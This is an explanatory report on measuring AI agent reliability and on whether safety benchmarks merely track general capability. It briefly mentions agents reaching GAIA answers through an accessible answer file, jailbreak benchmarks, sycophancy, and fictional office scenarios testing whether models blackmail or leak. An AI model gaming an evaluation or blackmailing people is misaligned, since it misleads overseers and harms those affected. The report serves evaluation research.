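# Designing reliability metrics for AI agents that do not simply track task accuracy

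## What does a reliability metric tell us that accuracy does not?

A reliability metric for an AI agent measures how the agent behaves when someone repeats a task, changes the conditions or asks the agent how sure it is. Accuracy, which most benchmarks report, measures only how often the agent succeeds. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many reliability metrics use the same record of successes and failures as accuracy.

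The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the 1970s and quote OpenAI's current definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A more mechanical description is more useful for measurement. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a language model inside a loop. The model writes text, and the surrounding software interprets that text as an action, such as a database query, and adds the result to the text the model works from in the next round. The surrounding software, including its instructions, tools and memory, is called the scaffold. Changing the scaffold can change the results even when the model stays the same, which is why *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), a shared system for running agent evaluations, analyses models and scaffolds as separate factors.

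A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for deciding success. Each task is one problem, and a run is one attempt at it by an agent. Accuracy (P) is the share of all runs on the benchmark that succeed. If evaluators run every task several times (K), each task also has its own success rate (p), and P is the average of p over all tasks.

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks. The first always solves the same six and always fails the other four. The second has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 60% accuracy, and a benchmark that runs each task only once isn't enough to distinguish them.

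The two agents are very different products for whoever deploys them. A few repeated tests show which four tasks the first agent fails, so the deployer can send those to a person and leave the other six to the agent. Repeated tests of the second agent identify no such tasks to reassign. On average, it would succeed on only 3.6 of the ten tasks in both of two runs (0.6 × 0.6 × 10), and a task it completed in testing will still fail four times in ten when customers use it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency, gives this as the main reason to look beyond accuracy, since targeted fixes are possible only when failures occur on a fixed set of tasks.

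The second agent can be the better choice when somebody can easily check the answers, because it can try again after a failure. Three tries give it a 94% chance of at least one success on any task, whereas the first agent will fail the same four tasks however often it tries. The first agent also loses some of its advantage if real requests differ from the ten in the test, because the deployer then has to work out what the four failures have in common.

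The difference shows in the per-task success rates, which are six ones and four zeros for the first agent and all 0.6 for the second. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of p across tasks (V) is 0.24 for the first agent and zero for the second.

### Why identical requests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support agent has a 64% probability of looking up the order next, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of refusing. If the software draws at random from these probabilities, runs will differ. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. At temperature zero,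 the software always takes that token, so identical requests should give identical text.

The same prompt often doesn't produce the same text. Hydari and Iqbal's *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the output can depend on whether the server handles a prompt alone or together with other requests. Because computers store the model's numbers to limited precision, rounding can make (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) differ in the last digits. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one ranks higher. Following Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the paper attributes much of the variation to the way servers group different users' requests into batches. The size of a batch varies with traffic and can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

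How much this matters depends on how evenly the model splits probability among possible next tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. If one token were far more likely than the rest at every step, the model's output would rarely vary. But a long run has many steps, and a single different token affects everything the model writes after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small early differences can grow into divergent chains of thought, especially in reasoning models (which write out long working before they answer), and eventually affect accuracy.

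If two runs of an agent differ by one token, one can escalate a case while the other looks up the order, and from then on they work from different information. In a chatbot, the same difference may change only the phrasing. Web pages also change and tools time out, which adds variation that no temperature setting affects.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) aims to measure what accuracy leaves out. It divides reliability into four dimensions, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures kill people. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its confidence signals when it is likely to fail. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is whether the harm stays limited when it fails.

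Engineers usually define reliability differently, as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. That is much closer to a success rate than to any of the four dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this definition but propose twelve metrics instead for now. They argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an AI agent or what range of requests it should be expected to receive.

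| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | How far repeated runs of a task agree in succeeding or failing |
| | Trajectory consistency (distribution) | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Trajectory consistency (sequence) | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resource consistency | How steady cost, time and number of calls stay from run to run |
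| Robustness | Fault robustness | How much of the normal accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment robustness | How much survives when data and tools change format |
| | Prompt robustness | How much survives when the instructions have new wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success |
| | Discrimination | How well confidence ranks successes above failures |
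| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the outcome, case by case |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when the agent does break a rule |

The outcome consistency metric distinguishes the two 60% agents. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, under the same policy. An airline that treats two customers in the same position differently may annoy one of them and also face a legal problem.

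An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier score to measure predictability. Safety is excluded because averaging can hide rare catastrophic failures. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still get a good average.

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA (General AI Assistants) consists of questions that most people can answer with some patience but that require several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. The agent's answer has to match a short reference answer. The study used 165 GAIA tasks at three levels of difficulty. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings under a set of company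 rules, and a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. Of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so the study used only the other 26. With so few tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

Each agent ran every task five times. The evaluators set the temperature to zero where they could, to exclude variation from random sampling. Six of the 15 entries are reasoning models, which do not let users set the temperature, so some of their variation may still come from sampling. GAIA agents also used the live web, which changes between runs.

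Further runs changed the conditions:

- For prompt robustness, the model GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. The rewrites should preserve the meaning exactly, but one published example goes further. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewrite asks "whats the population of paris", which spares the agent a step.
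- For fault robustness, the test software made calls to tools and other services fail with probability 0.2, mostly through timeouts and server errors. In the published pseudocode it then retries a failing call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before the agent receives any error. By this report's own calculation about one fault in ten gets through (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), or some 2% of all calls. If the code ran as printed, the test was a good deal milder than "0.2" suggests.
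- For environment robustness, the evaluators altered the tool interfaces, for example by renaming fields or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock, without changing the information in them.

After finishing a task, each agent also rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models cannot see the models' internal probabilities. To measure safety, they had GPT-4o read the full record of each run and judge whether the agent had broken any rule, and how badly.

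The main finding is that 24 months of new models brought only small improvements in overall reliability, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The preprint had reached much the same conclusion from 14 models and 18 months of releases. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* records that the group has since added newer models, corrected its formula for outcome consistency, and closed several routes by which agents could get at the GAIA answers, including an answer file in a folder the agent could open. The finding held after these changes, which makes it more credible. However, it is still based on only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and covers no model released after May 2026.

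Whether an improvement is "small" also depends on the scale. A ten-point rise in accuracy is not the same amount of progress as a ten-point rise in a composite score, and nothing in the design puts the two on a common scale. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a version of this problem in *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint. They note that a straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to stay linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

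### The claim of independence

Comparing reliability with accuracy is most informative if the two are separate measurements, and Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". Their blog post explains that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. They separate the two by normalisation, as when a robustness score divides accuracy under faults by accuracy without them, and by conditioning, as when harm severity counts only the tasks in which the agent broke a rule. They list this approach among the study's limitations and acknowledge that it may work better in some settings than in others.

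One way to check the claim is to correlate each reliability metric with accuracy across the 15 agents. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is positive if agents with higher accuracy tend to have higher reliability scores, and near zero if there is no linear trend.

An agent with 100% accuracy succeeds on every run of every task, so its outcome consistency must also be perfect. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but call the point "practically vacuous", since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and two of them can have the same accuracy but fail in quite different ways. The two 60% agents are an example of the latter, and they show that accuracy does not determine reliability. However, a metric that distinguishes those two agents could still rise with accuracy on average.

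## What would it mean for a metric to be independent of accuracy?

"Independent of accuracy" can mean at least three different things:

- Full range: an agent of any accuracy could get any score on the metric.
- Statistical independence: among the agents that people have actually built, accuracy gives no information about the score.
- Invariance: if an agent's accuracy rises while the reliability property stays as it was, the score stays the same.

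Rabanser and colleagues write that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one highly reliable, which is a claim about range. Their blog post describes metrics built so that accuracy gains "don't automatically lead to reliability gains", which is closer to invariance. Statistical independence has to be tested with data. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews, asked for a correlation analysis of the twelve metrics, in case consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated and the overall score counts the same thing twice.

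A metric can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two. Calibration, for example, has full range, because an agent of any accuracy can state any confidence. But an agent that states 90% confidence after every task and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 points, which gives it a calibration score of 0.7. If a developer raises its accuracy to 80% and it still states 90%, the score rises to 0.9, although the agent is no better at telling its successes from its failures. In a group of agents that all state 90%, calibration would rise with accuracy until accuracy reached 90%.

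A metric can be statistically independent of accuracy in a sample by accident. Suppose the metric is the chance that two runs of the same task agree, meaning both succeed or both fail. If an agent has the same success rate p on every task, that chance is p² + (1 − p)². It rises from 0.5 at 50% accuracy to 0.68 at 80%, even though success on each run is still left to chance. The metric also lacks full range, because an agent with 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.68 (success rates that vary across tasks only increase agreement). Yet if an evaluator happened to test two agents with 50% accuracy that scored 0.7 and 0.9, and two with 80% accuracy that had the same two scores, accuracy and agreement would be unrelated in that sample.

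The rate of identity checks in a customer-service benchmark could have invariance alone. Suppose the benchmark fails any run in which the agent doesn't check the caller's identity. An agent checks in 90% of runs but succeeds in only half, because it often miscalculates refunds. Improving its arithmetic raises its accuracy to 70% and leaves the rate of checks at 90%. The metric lacks full range, since an agent with 90% accuracy must have made the check in at least 90% of runs. It will probably also correlate with accuracy if the companies that train agents to calculate correctly also train them to follow rules.

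A correlation near zero is weak evidence for any of the three kinds of independence. Suppose three agents have accuracies of 20%, 50% and 80%, and each agent has the same chance of success on every task. Their agreement scores are 0.68, 0.5 and 0.68. The correlation between accuracy and agreement is exactly zero, even though accuracy determines the score, because the relation is U-shaped and correlation measures only linear association. If the sample contained only agents above 50%, the same metric would correlate strongly with accuracy.

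Invariance matters most for the Princeton study's main finding, that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. If the metrics automatically rise with accuracy, part of even that small improvement is an artefact. If they automatically fall as accuracy rises, the study understates the progress in reliability.

### Mathematical coupling and real association

A metric may correlate with accuracy because of how evaluators compute it, or because better agents really are more reliable. The first case is mathematical coupling, which Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, defines as correlating two variables when one contains all or part of the other, directly or indirectly. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive or Constrained?* illustrates this with a simulation that generated resting and total energy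 use for 100 imaginary people as unrelated random numbers. Subtracting resting use from total use gives the energy spent on activity, which correlates negatively with resting use only because of the subtraction.

Coupling can also reverse a conclusion. Tu reanalysed data on 47 dental lesions that surgeons had treated to make the pockets around the teeth shallower. Initial depth correlated at 0.35 with percentage reduction, and the usual significance test suggested that deep pockets improved proportionally more. But because initial depth is part of the formula for percentage reduction, the expected correlation would have been about 0.63, not zero, if pockets of every depth had improved by the same percentage on average. The observed correlation was well below 0.63, so the deep pockets had improved proportionally less.

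However, two quantities that share a component aren't always correlated. In another of Tu's examples, a treatment lowers every patient's blood pressure to exactly 80% of its starting value. The ratio of the two readings is then 0.8 for every patient, whatever the starting value, even though the starting value is the denominator. So a robustness score doesn't necessarily track accuracy just because it has accuracy in its denominator.

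If more accurate agents really are more reliable, a good reliability metric should show it. For example, a model that understands instructions better may solve more tasks and also cope better when a customer phrases a request oddly, and a robustness metric should be higher for such a model. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size within a model family, while smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The correlations alone don't show how much of this comes from the agents and how much from the formulas, and correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability have the same problem. To separate the two, evaluators need to know what correlation to expect if the underlying reliability property did not change with accuracy.

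### Testing a metric on artificial agents

Simulation can supply that comparison, because the person who writes the simulation decides what changes and what doesn't. A test of invariance has five steps:

1. Express the reliability property as a number and fix it. For example, half of the tasks always give an agent the same result, and on the other half each run is a fresh draw.
2. Generate artificial agents with different accuracies (P). On the tasks with a fixed result, a share P always succeeds. On the others, each run succeeds with probability P.
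3. Simulate the runs and compute the metric exactly as for a real agent, with the same number of tasks and runs.
4. Repeat this many times and plot the average score against accuracy. An invariant metric gives a flat line.
5. Hold accuracy fixed and make the property worse. The score should now fall.

The last step is necessary because a metric that gives every agent 0.7 would pass the other four.

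The chance of two runs agreeing fails this test. For the agents just described, its expected value rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.79 at 70% and 0.91 at 90%, although the share of tasks with a fixed result stays the same.

The accuracy ratio shows how much depends on the first step. If faults ruin one in ten of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the ratio is 0.9 at every accuracy, so the metric is independent of accuracy. If faults instead halve the odds of success (successes divided by failures), an agent with 50% accuracy drops to 33%, a ratio of 0.67, and one with 90% accuracy drops to 82%, a ratio of 0.91. Both patterns could reasonably describe an agent whose robustness has not changed, but the ratio stays constant only in the first. Medical statisticians have a similar dispute about which measure of a treatment's effect carries over between patient groups with different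 underlying risks. Doi and colleagues proposed replacing risk ratios with odds ratios, and Xiao, Chu and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*.

Psychologists have already applied this kind of test to measures of human self-knowledge. In a typical experiment, people make a simple perceptual judgment and rate their confidence in it. Researchers want to measure how well the ratings distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, separately from how good people are at the task. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, simulated observers with a fixed amount of noise in their confidence ratings and varied how clearly they perceived the stimulus. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose with task performance even though the noise stayed the same.

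That result was expected, and researchers had designed two corrected measures to avoid it. Both estimate how good an ideal observer would have to be at the task to produce equally informative ratings. One subtracts the person's actual performance from this estimate, and the other divides the estimate by that performance. In the simulation, the subtraction measure fell clearly as performance improved. The ratio was steadier, but it dropped towards zero when performance approached guessing and declined slightly above about 80% correct. Data from real experiments showed a similar pattern. Dividing by performance reduced the dependence without removing it, and the same could happen with agent metrics.

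For the real data, Guggenmos also split each person's trials in half, computing performance from one half and the self-knowledge score from the other. If the same trials supplied both measures, a lucky streak would affect both and create a correlation by itself. With five runs per task, an agent evaluator could likewise compute accuracy from some runs and the reliability metric from the others, though the estimates would be noisier.

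Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, ran the reverse check on 17 measures. For 2%, 4% or 6% of trials, Rahnev lowered the confidence on correct answers by one point and raised it on wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should, but many also depended strongly on task performance. A metric can therefore respond to the property it is meant to measure and still be a poor basis for comparing agents that differ in accuracy.

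Rahnev warns that simulations cannot replace real data, because nobody knows in advance how well the simulated process matches the real one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) encountered this problem. It validated its method on synthetic agents that drew answers with known probabilities before turning to real benchmarks. The real evaluations produced failures that the synthetic ones had not, because real models had few possible answers to choose from and gave some of them far more often than others. A simple simulation can reveal a problem with a metric, but passing one shows only that the metric works if agents behave like the simulated ones.

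### Agents that always fail or always succeed

A much quicker test is to calculate the score a useless agent would get. Such an agent might answer every request with the same refusal, fail every task and report zero confidence each time. Its runs would always agree and its confidence would always be exactly right. The table gives its scores under the Princeton definitions, beside those of an agent that always succeeds under normal conditions.

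| Metric | Always fails, reports zero confidence | Always succeeds under normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy ratio | Undefined (zero divided by zero) | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Calibration | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Discrimination | Undefined (no successes to rank) | Undefined (no failures to rank) |
| Brier score (one minus the error) | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
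| Compliance | 1, if refusing breaks no rule | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The useless agent's overall reliability score depends on how the software handles undefined metrics. The agent's robustness is undefined, and so is its resource consistency, which uses only successful runs. By this report's calculation, the overall score is 0.56 if the software enters 0 for each undefined metric and 1 if it enters 1.

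The perfect scores are defensible. The agent is consistent, and it correctly predicts that it will fail, so nobody who reads its confidence reports will rely on it. The scores mislead only when someone uses them to rank agents or decide which one to deploy.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by building success into the metric. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures whether an agent produces the same correct outcome every time, using pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed. The useless agent scores zero. But k successes in a row are at most as likely as one, so pass^k can never exceed accuracy and therefore lacks full range.

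*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a benchmark for computer-aided design agents, reports several separate measures together. Its silent-failure rate is the share of attempts in which the agent produces a valid solid object and declares the job done, but the object fails at least one check. An agent that never claims to have finished gets a perfect rate of zero, so the benchmark also reports the success rate, how often agents claim to be done, and how often those claims are correct. The same remedy applies to the Princeton metrics. Any metric on which a useless agent can get a perfect score needs to be reported with accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues themselves recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy.

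### Do better agents make the metrics redundant?

Some critics object that separate reliability metrics will lose their purpose as agents improve, because there will be hardly any failures left to describe. The Princeton group replies that this is true only in the limit of perfect accuracy.

The objection applies to agreement between runs well before that limit. At 99% accuracy, two runs of a task must agree at least 98% of the time, so agents' agreement rates can differ by at most two percentage points. Rescaling can restore the range, as the outcome-consistency formula attempts to do, but the rescaled score then depends on very few failures.

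Several other metrics can vary even when accuracy is perfect. An agent that always succeeds under normal conditions may not be robust, because it may fail when a tool times out. It can also report 50% confidence in work that is always right, or reach the right result by breaking a rule. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, so nothing went wrong, but a fraudster who guessed a reference could get through the same way.

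The severity of failures doesn't depend on their frequency. Rabanser and colleagues think that reliability would stop being an issue for autonomous agents in high-stakes work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, though they give no calculation. At 99.999%, an agent would still fail about ten times in a million requests, and those failures could be misspelled names or deleted databases. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

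In practice, high accuracy can make failures too rare to study. The Princeton study ran 26 τ-bench tasks five times each, for 130 runs, and an agent with 99% accuracy would fail in only one or two of them. In the study's 825 GAIA runs, it would fail in about eight. An estimate of discrimination based on one or two failures would be close to worthless. Evaluators would need far more runs or harder tasks, even though the metric would still matter to the agent's users.

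## Do safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability?

Scores on safety benchmarks, like reliability metrics, can improve just because a model is more capable. A truthfulness benchmark, for example, may consist of factual questions, and a model that knows more will get more of them right even if no one has made it safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tests how common this problem is. The title refers to presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

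Until then, people had mostly relied on arguments, which were easy to find for either side. For instance, one can argue that a very intelligent system won't fall for simple trick inputs, or that it might, because intelligent humans still fall for optical illusions. Ren and colleagues list such arguments for most areas of safety research and conclude that they are a poor guide to the measured results.

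### A single score for general capability

The method has three steps:

1. Run every model on a set of capability benchmarks and put the results in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each model's value on it is its general capability score.
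3. Rank the models by capability score and by their results on a safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer. The Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

In this invented example, four models take two capability benchmarks (maths and knowledge) and three safety benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Fairness | Candour |
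|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.4 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −1.2 | 45 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 0.8 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 1.8 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Correlation with capability score | | | | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

Model A's maths result is 1.34 standard deviations below the mean, and its knowledge result is 0.63 below. With only two benchmarks that correlate positively, the first principal component gives both the same weight, 0.71. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.34 − 0.63) = −1.4. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that B and C swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Fairness has no overall relation to capability, and the more capable models tend to be less candid.

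The real matrix had 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, logic, medicine and mathematics. The first principal component captured 71% of the variance, so one number per model summarises most of the differences between the models. As a check, Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety benchmarks with the computation used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26, and found mostly similar results.

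For comparison, the paper notes that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main US college admission tests, correlate at 0.82. The 12 capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.68 on average. The paper counts any correlation below 0.40 as low.

### High, low and negative correlations

The table gives the main results for chat models. Each result uses all 26 models, except the one for Chatbot Arena, which did not list some of them. The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score.

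| Area | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | How often users prefer the model's answer to a rival's | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
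| | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about people, with enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| | Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous | Questions about people, without enough information to answer | −0.37 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Picking the true answer over a common misconception | 0.81 |
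| Adversarial robustness | ANLI | Logic problems that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| | AdvGLUE | Ordinary language tasks with misleading edits | 0.66 |
| | GCG | Refusing harmful requests that end in a computer-generated attack string | −0.28 |
| | Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests wrapped in tricks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| Calibration | Brier score | See below | 0.96 |
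| | Root-mean-square calibration error | See below | 0.20 |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they tested correlated highly with capability. Tests of whether a model knows the right answer, such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA, tended to have high correlations, while tests of how it behaves, such as Sycophancy and the jailbreak benchmarks, had low or negative ones. They suggest this distinction for ethics benchmarks but warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

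The misleading edits in AdvGLUE did not make the benchmark less correlated with capability than the same language tasks without the edits, which had a correlation of 0.62. A robustness metric based on accuracy under mild attack therefore still largely measures ordinary accuracy.

A safety benchmark that has a strong negative correlation with capability also still depends on capability. WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on dangerous subjects, scored so that fewer correct answers count as safer. This makes it a capability test with the sign reversed, which is a clear case of mathematical coupling. Ren and colleagues reasonably say that nobody can use it for safetywashing, since building a more capable model makes the score worse. But a developer could improve the score by building a less capable model, and anyone comparing two models' scores still needs to know how capable each model is.

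### Two ways to score calibration

The two calibration measures in the table gave very different results. Both compare a model's confidence in its answers with how often it is right. The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome across all answers. Root-mean-square calibration error groups answers by confidence, then compares the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers.

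A model that is right 60% of the time and always has 60% confidence has zero calibration error, as does one that is right 90% of the time and always has 90% confidence. The second model has the better Brier score, because the Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and at 0.99 with accuracy in image classifiers. Calibration error, reversed so that higher is better, correlated at 0.20 and 0.15 with the same two measures.

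Ren and colleagues therefore recommend calibration error for comparing models, but it was less independent of accuracy on two other question sets. The correlations there for chat models were 0.39 and 0.48, and the second is above their own limit for "low". The Princeton study's overall reliability score includes the Brier score, and that alone could make the overall score rise with accuracy.

Ren and colleagues advise building the control for accuracy into the metric itself, as calibration error does by leaving out the second term of the Brier score. A simpler remedy would be to use the Brier score only to compare methods on a single model, where differences in accuracy may matter less, but they doubt that people would keep to such a rule. Early research on how well image classifiers handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy, and later work gradually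 stopped using them. BBQ included its disambiguated questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, yet Google reported results on them as a safety measure. If a metric becomes popular and developers can improve it by making models more capable, they will probably do so.

### Does a high correlation make a benchmark useless?

A developer can still use TruthfulQA to learn whether a chatbot repeats common misconceptions, even if the capability score would have predicted most of the result. Ren and colleagues are mainly concerned with how people use safety benchmark scores. If a property improves whenever models become more capable, they think that safety researchers should work on something else and that developers should not present the improvement as the result of safety work.

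They also point out that a low correlation is no proof of quality. A benchmark that gave out random scores would correlate with nothing.

A high correlation also doesn't show whether more capable models are really safer or the two benchmarks just measure the same skill. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which is to change a model's personality traits and check whether its safety score moves while its capability stays constant. If so, the benchmark probably measures something besides competence. This resembles the last step of the test on artificial agents, except that it uses a real model.

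### How much the correlations depend on the sample

With 26 models, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.6, by this report's calculation. The true uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent. Eight of them belong to a single family, Qwen 1.5.

Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis on 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The high correlations stayed high, with TruthfulQA going from 0.81 to 0.70 and disambiguated BBQ from 0.77 to 0.84. The low correlations were much less stable. Ambiguous BBQ went from −0.37 to 0.31, and resistance to human-written jailbreaks from −0.31 to −0.79. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that some benchmarks track capability than that others do not.

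Correlations are also usually stronger across a wide range of ability than a narrow one, and these 26 models have between half a billion and 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A benchmark that mostly separates very small models from large ones could still help show how leading models differ.

Results also depend on how researchers summarise capability. Most of the 12 capability benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and so are several of the safety benchmarks that correlate highly with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that two benchmarks rank models more similarly if they share a score format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings better than whether the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same concept.

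TruthfulQA may be an example. When models chose among given answers, the correlation with capability was 0.81. When they wrote their own answers and a language model judged whether these were true, it was 0.33. But that version gives credit for saying "I have no comment". Once the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73.

### Newer models and agents

The 2024 figures describe older chat models, not today's agents. All 26 were open models from 2023 and early 2024, and most of the benchmarks used short questions and no tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored clearly above all of them when Ren and colleagues added it as a comparison, and current models are far ahead of GPT-4o.

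The correlations can also change as models improve. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more human misconceptions from their training text, but still larger models later reversed the trend. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend rechecking the correlations whenever training methods change.

In the broadest check so far, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks because most models did about equally well on them or because formatting problems distorted the ranking, which left 48. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks on the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for both the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after.

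One of their examples shows how a bias test can become a reasoning test. In a BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the information is missing. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

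The study interprets the weak correlations among safety benchmarks cautiously. Two bias benchmarks may disagree because one is bad, or because "bias" covers several different things. The tasks were also single questions and answers, so the study provides little evidence about agents.

The best evidence for agents comes from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with MMLU and with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of safe records the model labels safe, correlated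 at only 0.16, although both scores come from the same answers.

F1 also fails the useless-agent test, because a model that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

AgentHarm, another of the four, asks agents to carry out harmful tasks and counts how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries and fails gets the same safety credit as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues could compare on three benchmarks, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and nearly the lowest GPQA score. It may have refused most requests or been unable to complete them.

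Wang and colleagues' study also illustrates how unreliable correlations are when few models are tested. R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across their first nine models, but at 0.16 across 20. Its correlation with AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

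Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 when Wang and colleagues increased the number to 40, but the sample is too small to tell whether the relation really weakened. AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak resistance after adjustment for capability, so AgentHarm probably measures willingness to help with harmful requests as well as competence.

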